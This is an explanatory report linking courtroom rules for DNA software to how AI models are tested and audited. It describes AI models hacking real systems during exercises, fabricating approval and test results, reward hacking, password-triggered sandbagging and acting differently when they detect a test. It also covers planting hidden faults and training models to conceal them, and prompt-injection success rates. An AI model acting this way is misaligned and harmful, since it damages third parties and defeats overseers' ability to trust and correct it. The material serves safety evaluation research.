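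*Anderson* and *Pickett* differ most clearly on who has to accept the software. Bove looked only to specialists in forensic DNA. He worried that if computer scientists also had a say, there would be no clear limit on which fields to include, since nearly every science now uses software. He took no position on whether DNA programs should meet the software standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which Adams had relied on in New Jersey. Bove's worry is reasonable, but a court could limit the wider test to cases where the software itself produces the disputed conclusion. Nobody can check an entire TrueAllele run by hand, as a chemist can check a spreadsheet's arithmetic.

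The two courts also answered different legal questions. The New Jersey judges decided what a defendant may see before a reliability hearing, while Bove decided whether the prosecution had proved enough at such a hearing. He wrote that *Daubert* is not "a criminal discovery device" and pointed to other rules that make prosecutors disclose evidence. Those rules mostly cover material the prosecution already holds, and Cybergenetics does not give its code to the laboratories that use its program. In practice, a defendant in New Jersey now has a better chance of seeing the code in state court than in federal court.

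The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had been less willing to assume that DNA software was reliable. In *United States v. Russell* (2024), it faulted a trial judge for admitting STRmix results without a *Daubert* hearing and held that the error might have mattered. It relied largely on NIST's 2021 draft, which raised concerns about the lack of accepted criteria for complex, faint mixtures. Bove replied that NIST had removed this passage from its final report. He acknowledged that NIST still complained about the shortage of public data, but said *Daubert* has never required that kind of outside review.

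### Proposed Rule 707

When an expert relies on software, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable, in line with *Daubert*. The standard is less clear when a party offers a computer's conclusion without an expert, for example through an officer who ran a facial recognition system but doesn't know how it works.

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in November 2024 to draft a rule for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of what the rule might cover. The draft, published in August 2025 as Rule 707, would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to this evidence. It would rarely matter for TrueAllele or STRmix, because an analyst almost always testifies about their results.

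The law firm Baker Botts counted more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, reported that others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought courts already needed it, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether a party should always have to bring an expert or could rely on unbiased validation tests.

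The revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) covers "artificial intelligence" instead. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. A party would also have to warn its opponent before using such evidence. The committee's accompanying note tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opponent can get access to it, but it does not tell them to require the source code.

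Under the committee's note, a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. But a party can overcome this without explaining the system's results, by having an expert describe how it was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The committee does not say how low the error rate must be or how many tests are enough.

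Jurors may also trust a machine more than they should, since lawyers can't cross-examine it. In November 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) tentatively agreed to address this in the note. The revised note suggests that judges remind jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong.

The committee discussed the revised rule on 7 May 2026. Its members include Valerie Caproni, the judge who ordered the disclosure of FST's code. The committee decided not to publish the rule for another round of comments until it had consulted technology experts. It scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group LCJ. By early November the rule was still a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*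 reported that officials were gradually moving towards shelving the project.

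## Behavioural tests of AI models and their limits

The committee's draft note would let a party offer a low error rate in place of an explanation of how an AI system reached its result. Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, rely on similar evidence when deciding whether to release one. They give the model tasks, record what it does, and publish the results in a document called a system card.

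### What one system card reports

The American company Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it directly. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests reported in the card.

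Anthropic's broadest test of misbehaviour is an automated audit, in which another AI model acts as an investigator. The investigator gets one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people, and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. It can play the user, invent tools and their results, and start again if an approach fails. Some sessions give the tested model real tools on an isolated computer (a sandbox). Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions. A judge, also an AI model, then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as helping with fraud or claiming to have finished a task that it hadn't.

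Anthropic reports average scores, which are not error rates. The judge scores almost every session for almost every behaviour, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. On overall misbehaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than the earlier Mythos 5. It accepted users' unproven claims to have permission for something harmful more readily than Opus 5 did.

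A DNA validation study checks results against known answers, but the audit relies only on the judge's opinion. Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the investigators, so it could miss a fault that it shared with its successor. Anthropic's staff read hundreds of transcripts from the wider assessment, a small fraction of the total.

Other tests count failures directly. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the model will follow them. Anthropic tried such attacks on Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 simulated browsing tasks. With the extra safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.6%) worked, affecting 10 of the 110 tasks (9%). The higher figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying. In 21 of the 29 cases, the session had switched to an older Claude model after a filter flagged a request as risky. The results therefore describe the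 product customers use better than they describe the new model.

Outside evaluators often have little time. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to assess how well it could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. It took no payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. METR was more independent than Perlin, who validated his own company's program, but it still got most of its evidence from the developer.

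Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended) was "low", up from "very low" previously. It raised the rating because of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems, not because of the audit scores.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

When Anthropic repeated the browsing test with its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27%. One attempt in 1,100 had succeeded against the previous model, Fable 5, so these results don't show that the new model is safer.

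A larger test helps less than one might expect, because people use AI models so often. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03%. A DNA laboratory might accept that rate, but over a billion uses it would allow up to 300,000 failures.

For the worst failures, such as helping someone build a weapon, even a rate of one in a million could be too high. A run of 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of missing a failure that rare.

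Anthropic used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with the staff's internal discussions, and the comparison showed that the draft's list of blind spots left out some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic responded that no feasible number of sessions could measure behaviours that rare, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

Developers can improve their chances of finding a failure by testing scenarios that are likely to provoke one. If a scenario makes a failure 1,000 times more likely than in ordinary use, 10,000 such tests are as informative as 10 million ordinary ones. But nobody knows the true multiplier, and it may be close to zero for a failure that the people writing the scenarios never imagined.

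Monitoring a model in use can find some of what the tests miss. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation from the user. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of ordinary sessions, a sample of 4,100 sessions has only about a one-in-three chance of including it.

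### Why AI use is harder to sample than DNA mixtures

DNA mixtures differ in a few ways that affect the software's results, such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA. A laboratory can test most of the combinations it expects and refuse to analyse the rest.

Nobody has a similar list for a general-purpose AI model. A session might involve any subject or language, and the model might have access to a person's email, a company's code or other AI agents. Even if only ten features mattered and each had four possible settings, there would be more than a million combinations. Anthropic's 4,100 sessions also amount to fewer than 4,100 separate tests, because two investigators worked through the same conversation scenarios. The TrueAllele study that made 40 mixtures from five donors had a similar weakness.

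Anthropic lists several gaps in its audit. Most sessions are in English, few are very long, and few involve several AI agents working together. The model may also realise from flaws in a simulated computer that it isn't in real use.

One possible remedy is to test on real conversations, and Anthropic starts some audit sessions from its employees' actual work. It does so sparingly because the audit might otherwise fit a few situations too closely. It is also unnatural for one model to continue a conversation that another model wrote.

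Past use is an imperfect guide to how a new model will behave, because people give more capable models harder tasks, and the models find new ways to do them. Anthropic had used older models to check its training tasks for loopholes, but they missed some that Mythos 5.1 could exploit. When staff re-examined the tasks that involve operating a computer, they found that about half rewarded cheating or left room for it.

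### Evaluation awareness

A test of any size can mislead if the product behaves differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Measurements on the road exposed the deception before anyone found the code responsible. Those measurements were also behavioural tests, but the software didn't detect that the cars were being tested.

Volkswagen deliberately designed its software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training includes many artificial tasks and much text about AI. This ability, called evaluation awareness, does no harm if the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles.

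The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic used a stricter measure when it released the model in November. It counted only sessions in which tools for reading the model's activations linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card:

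| Model | Audit sessions in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the percentages alone can't tell a reader how far to adjust the audit's results.

For a rough estimate, suppose that failures would be equally common in all sessions if the model never recognised a test, and that awareness prevented every failure in the 43% of sessions where it shaped a choice. All the measured failures would then come from the other 57%, so the true failure rate would be about 1.75 times the measured rate. A clean run of 10,000 tests would count as only 5,700 tests, and the limit would rise from 300,000 to about 530,000 failures in a billion uses.

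That is a modest correction, but the model probably recognises some test scenarios more often than others. A scenario in which the model could copy its weights to an outside server may be among the most important to test and the easiest to recognise as a test. If the model recognised 99% of such scenarios, the true failure rate could be 100 times the measured one.

A more direct approach is to change what the model is told about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempted the model to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2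 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also can't reveal how often the model cheats in real use, because both versions of the task were artificial. But it does measure the effect that cheema found missing, and the effect is large. If it holds up more widely, tests that announce themselves could understate some kinds of misbehaviour about fivefold.

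### Real systems mistaken for a test

Conversely, a model can mistake a real situation for a test. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving Claude models, and the company later found a fourth.

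All four of Anthropic's cases arose in exercises built by the same outside company. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the models' behaviour.

| Model | How it explained its surroundings | What it did |
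|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Said that the real internet was a simulation | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database |
| An internal research model | Investigated and concluded that it was on a copy of the internet | Broke into outside systems, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded the company's user data and deleted records |
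| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Treated outside computers as part of the exercise | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task |

Only Mythos 5 and the internal research model explained away the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

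In experiments on Mythos 5, Anthropic researchers showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from outside computers, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but tended not to once it was pursuing its goal.

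The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Its stated belief had surprisingly little influence on what it did. A blunt statement that the computer was on the public internet did stop the model from using its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

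Pre-release tests had given no warning of this. In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, though it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task. Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets.

The tests did contain a faint signal, which Anthropic discounted. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't proceed. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the extra tasks a mistake. A test that could reliably measure such a small difference might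 have changed the decision.

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. This time it was right, so the rates may overstate how often it would harm people it believed were real.

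The UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When the institute's researchers recreated the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sound advice, because a model that is willing to attack when it thinks nothing is real will be dangerous if it is mistaken.

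Anthropic found its four cases by searching records of what its models had done. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Like the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars, these searches revealed behaviour that the official tests had missed, but only after the models had attacked real companies.

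### What behavioural tests establish well

Behavioural tests are much better at proving that a model can fail than at proving that it won't. One recorded failure shows that a behaviour is possible, whatever is happening inside the model. Tests also measure common failures reliably. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, but didn't give them a password, every model tried to get login details in every run. That result is informative even with a small sample and no theory of the model's computations.

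Behavioural tests are also good evidence of ability, because a model can't solve a hard problem by pretending, although it can do badly on purpose. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work whose results can be checked, based partly on its strong performance at a task in AI research.

Developers can also compare two models on the same scenarios, or repeat a test after fixing a fault. Anthropic has added simulated versions of the hacking exercise to its standard tests, which makes it more likely to notice if a later model behaves as Mythos 5 did. Such comparisons are most reliable when the models recognise tests about equally often. The share of sessions in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, so an improvement in the audit scores could partly reflect better recognition of the audit.

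## Experiments on finding hidden faults inside AI models

When tests of an AI model find nothing, the model may have no serious fault, or the tests may have missed one. Researchers address this uncertainty with planted-fault experiments, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and a second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. The organisers can count the misses because they know the right answer, as a DNA laboratory does when it mixes samples from known donors. They can also give some investigators only a chat window and let others see the model's activations, then compare the results.

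### How researchers plant a fault

The organisers begin with an ordinary model and choose a flaw to plant in it, such as a secret bias towards one country's interests. They can train the model on conversations in which an assistant shows the flaw, or on thousands of invented documents, such as fictional test reports, that describe the model as having it. A model trained on such documents tends to behave as they describe.

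At this stage the model often discloses the flaw when asked, which would make the exercise too easy. The organisers therefore collect these disclosures and train the model to give unrevealing answers to the same questions. They check that it still shows the flawed behaviour and now rarely discloses it. They then give the investigators the model, a set of tools and a time limit, and compare the investigators' conclusions with the planted flaw.

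Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That result doesn't show which tools helped the teams find it, and some of the techniques didn't require access to the model's activations. In one, investigators make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which may reveal something it has learned to hide when writing as the assistant.

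### The UK AI Security Institute's game

A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, could reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether investigators could detect this. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test, and a "blue team" had to say which ones. Unlike Marks and colleagues, the organisers included harmless models, some with odd habits meant to attract suspicion.

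The red team trained the two sandbagging models to do badly unless the input contained a certain signal, so that the team could prove the hidden ability was there. Cedar imitated a much smaller model unless its instructions began with a meaningless string. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and it did better on those when the description of its tools was indented with two spaces instead of the usual four.

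| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate of the chance of sandbagging | Estimate after it could train the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A model that sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A model that sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A harmless model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | A harmless model that switches languages | 91% | 49% |
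| Yew | A harmless small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It classified only Oak correctly and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The probe results for Cedar had pointed to the right conclusion. To build the probes, the team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true or false statements, and trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting activations. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and after the game the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar received its password.

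The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, because double negatives in Baobab's and Oak's answers also set them off and Maple looked deceptive next to a small sample of ordinary conversations. The Maple effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger sample. The team had the best evidence of the first phase but still reached the wrong verdict, because it couldn't tell how often such probes raise false alarms on models like these. A validation study measures that rate for a DNA program.

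The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team was allowed to train its models to defeat the behavioural methods it expected but not tools that read activations.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question and measured whether the model's score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose enough to expose it. Oak's score on the hacking challenges would have risen by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try this. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and the team continued to suspect Baobab because its score on science questions rose by 10 points.

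Training was the blue team's most effective method, and it is not a form of interpretability. An auditor who uses it needs permission to train the model, but a company can allow this through its own servers without handing over the weights. The auditor doesn't need to understand any of the model's internal computations.

The game can't establish error rates, because it had one blue team and only ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. In that round, the blue team used only behavioural methods, caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may expose sandbagging more easily in models with a planted password than in models that sandbag without being built to.

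### AuditBench's comparison of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator because it can repeat an investigation many times without remembering the answer. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, using two ways to plant the flaw and two ways to train the model not to confess it. One flaw was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another was being sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

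| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the agent's helper had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second AI model helped by writing a wide range of inputs. These tools need more control over the input than a public chat window allows, but they don't need the model's weights or activations.

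The agent gained less from tools that read or alter activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, it succeeded an average of 46.9% of the time with five such tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On the models trained more strictly against confessing, its success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than without them.

In some cases internal tools found what ordinary questioning missed. For one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified the flaw in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each ideally matching one recognisable idea. The features related to AI governance, so the agent questioned the model about it. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations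 in words. But it succeeded in 15 by supplying the opening words of the model's replies, which required no internal access.

The honesty tool did harm because it often made models falsely confess to misconduct, and the agent followed these false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% for an improved version of the tool on the models trained on invented documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The best behavioural tool had reached 82.6% and 86.6% on the same two groups of models, so the improved internal tool roughly matched it, at least on the kind of model that is easier to audit.

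AuditBench contains no harmless models, and the scoring did not penalize the agent for making nine wrong guesses. The success rates therefore measure how often a tool helps someone find an existing flaw, but not how often it would lead them to report a flaw in a model that has none.

Access to training data can also reveal faults without interpretability. Anthropic found the loopholes in its computer-use tasks this way. Some methods combine several kinds of access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow training, and identified the subject of the training better than it could by prompting. An outside auditor would need a copy of the earlier model to do this.

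### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A more distinctive reason to look inside a model is that it may recognize when it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. If researchers can find and suppress the activation pattern that tracks this recognition, they can see whether the model behaves worse without it.

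They begin with two sets of prompts, one that looks like tests and one that looks like ordinary use. They run the model on both, record its activations at a chosen layer and average each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v. When the model processes a new prompt, they replace its activation h at that layer with h′:

h′ = h + λv

A negative λ pushes the model away from "this is a test", and a positive λ pushes it towards the idea.

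Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (4, 5) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary use. Then v is (3, 4). If a new prompt produces (5, 5), setting λ to −1 changes it to (2, 1), which is close to the ordinary average. Researchers can also remove the entire part of the activation that lies along v. Since v has length 5, the part of (5, 5) along it has length (5 × 3 + 5 × 4)/5 = 7. Removing that part leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v.

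The researchers then repeat the behavioural tests and compare results. They should also check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, and try random directions, because any large disturbance might change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports both checks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Pushing along the test direction at three layers changed the results of three tasks, while pushes of the same size in random directions had none of these effects. The model's general accuracy fell modestly.

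The same paper shows that activations can hold information that a model's answers don't reveal. Rewording some prompts made the model's answers about them worse than chance, but a probe trained only on the original wording still told the prompts apart almost perfectly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cautions that such probes may be detecting a prompt's format instead of the model's awareness of being tested.

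If misconduct rises when researchers suppress v, the direction for "this is a test", the reason may be that recognising the test had restrained the model, or that v overlaps with another direction. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that directions for quite different properties can make a model easier to talk into harmful answers, because they overlap with the direction for refusing. If v does too, suppressing it could increase misconduct even if awareness of the test had made no difference.

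The label on a direction can also mislead. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on an open model, GPT-OSS-20b. Pushing the model towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as pushing it towards scheming did. An auditor who tried only the scheming direction might draw a much more alarming conclusion than the evidence supports.

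A null result is also hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness did not make either of two models more self-preserving. Perhaps evaluation awareness had not been lowering their measured self-preservation, or perhaps the suppression was too weak to show an effect.

Researchers can plant a fault in a model to measure how well methods of suppressing it work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose output contains a marker more often when the situation looks like a test. Telling the model in its instructions that it was not being evaluated cut the marker's rate almost to zero, while altering its activations worked less well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training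 often controlled models better than internal methods did. But an instruction like this works only if the model treats it as true, and a model that is good at recognising tests may not.

### What Anthropic's system cards reported

Anthropic has used suppression on several models before releasing them. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model. In Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in recent earlier models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour.

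Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether it changes people's decisions. By that standard, the Opus 4.7 finding achieved little, since it did not stop the release. Readers of the system card did learn from it that the behavioural results were probably too favourable, which they could not have learned from those results alone. Suppression could also provide an estimate of how much the behaviour of Mythos 5.2 changes when the model is aware of a test, which cheema found missing from that model's system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

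The company also uses interpretability to study what a model represents while it misbehaves. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4a*, a companion summary, reports that internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment regularly appeared during the model's misconduct, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them.

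In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was occasionally reckless and that the model's activations suggested it was aware of breaking the rules at the time. The activation evidence made the recklessness seem less like confusion, but it gave no warning of the attacks on real systems.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into descriptions in words. An AI investigator used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. In one coding session, the model claimed that its second strategy had won "decisively" in its runs. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it". The model had no tools for running code, so the claim could be identified as false without the descriptions, but they helped in assessing whether the model had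 made an honest mistake or knew it was inventing a result.

A second example comes closer to something that behaviour alone would have missed. The model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it, and it handled the situation well. Nobody had mentioned graders, but at several points the tool described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model's written reasoning raised the possibility of a roleplay or a test only much later, and only briefly.

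Anthropic concluded that neither these patterns nor the others it found indicated significant misalignment. But the investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it was better suited to explaining known problems than to finding unknown ones. The activations also came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released.

The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce can be false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these tools can reveal that a model has silently fabricated something or been misled by a hint. Their improvements to the tools raised the scores and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that training a tool for longer could make it worse at some auditing tests, so a developer can't assume that more training makes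 a tool more reliable.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant a fault through brief, narrow training, while a fault in a released model may develop gradually through training on a huge variety of tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, easily readable part of a model's internal representations. Tests on planted faults could therefore overstate how well the same tools would find faults in released models.

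In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) planted flaws in 61 small models, using seven training methods, to test how easily tools that examine a model's internals could find them. Mixing a flaw into a stage of the model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. The difficulty also varied greatly between models that showed the flaw about equally strongly.

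Planting a fault can also make internal tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had reduced the models' chat quality to 86% of the starting model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from that model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a method that did less damage.

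They then tried nine interpretability tools on both sets, including the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. Models that recovered more of their general ability also tended to show larger gains in how well the logit lens helped an agent work out the rule. A tool may therefore perform poorly partly because the model is damaged.

Wang and colleagues also planted faults that a medical model could plausibly pick up by accident, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women or lower doses for Asian patients. These are more realistic than a rule about buying cars, but the researchers still chose them in advance and trained them directly into the model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted faults also helps with behaviour that arises naturally.

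Mythos 5's attacks on real systems revealed a serious fault, recklessness, that nobody had planted, so the model could be used to test whether internal tools help find such faults. Anthropic could give the model to an AI investigator whose training data ended before the incidents became public, once with access to its activations and once without. If the investigator found the recklessness only with that access, the result would be better evidence for internal tools than another success on a planted flaw.

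## Whether interpretability findings can be reproduced

Even if an interpretability tool finds a real fault in a model, a regulator will want to know whether a second team using the same tool would find it. PCAST asked whether forensic methods are repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and AI researchers have begun to ask the same of interpretability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines because the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, so people who build medical AI, for example, can't certify interpretability findings.

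### How researchers find a circuit

Most of the evidence on whether analysts agree concerns circuits. To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a network of components joined by connections, called edges, and look for the edges that matter for a particular task. A common test task is to finish a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the right answer is "Anna".

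The basic technique, activation patching, takes three runs of the model (Makou, Niu and colleagues, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Researchers first run the model on the original sentence and record its activations. They then run it on a corrupted sentence, for example one with the names changed so that "Anna" is no longer the answer. Finally, they rerun the original sentence but replace one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. If the model becomes much less confident in "Anna", that component mattered.

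Testing every edge this way is slow, so many tools estimate the effects with a mathematical shortcut and keep the edges with the highest scores. The analyst has to make several choices that have no single right answer: which shortcut to use, what to replace an activation with, how to measure the effect, and how many edges to keep.

Circuits often change when the analyst draws a new sample of prompts, even with all the settings kept the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) redrew their sample of prompts 100 times and looked for a circuit each time, using three small models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits were less stable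 in the larger models than in the smallest.

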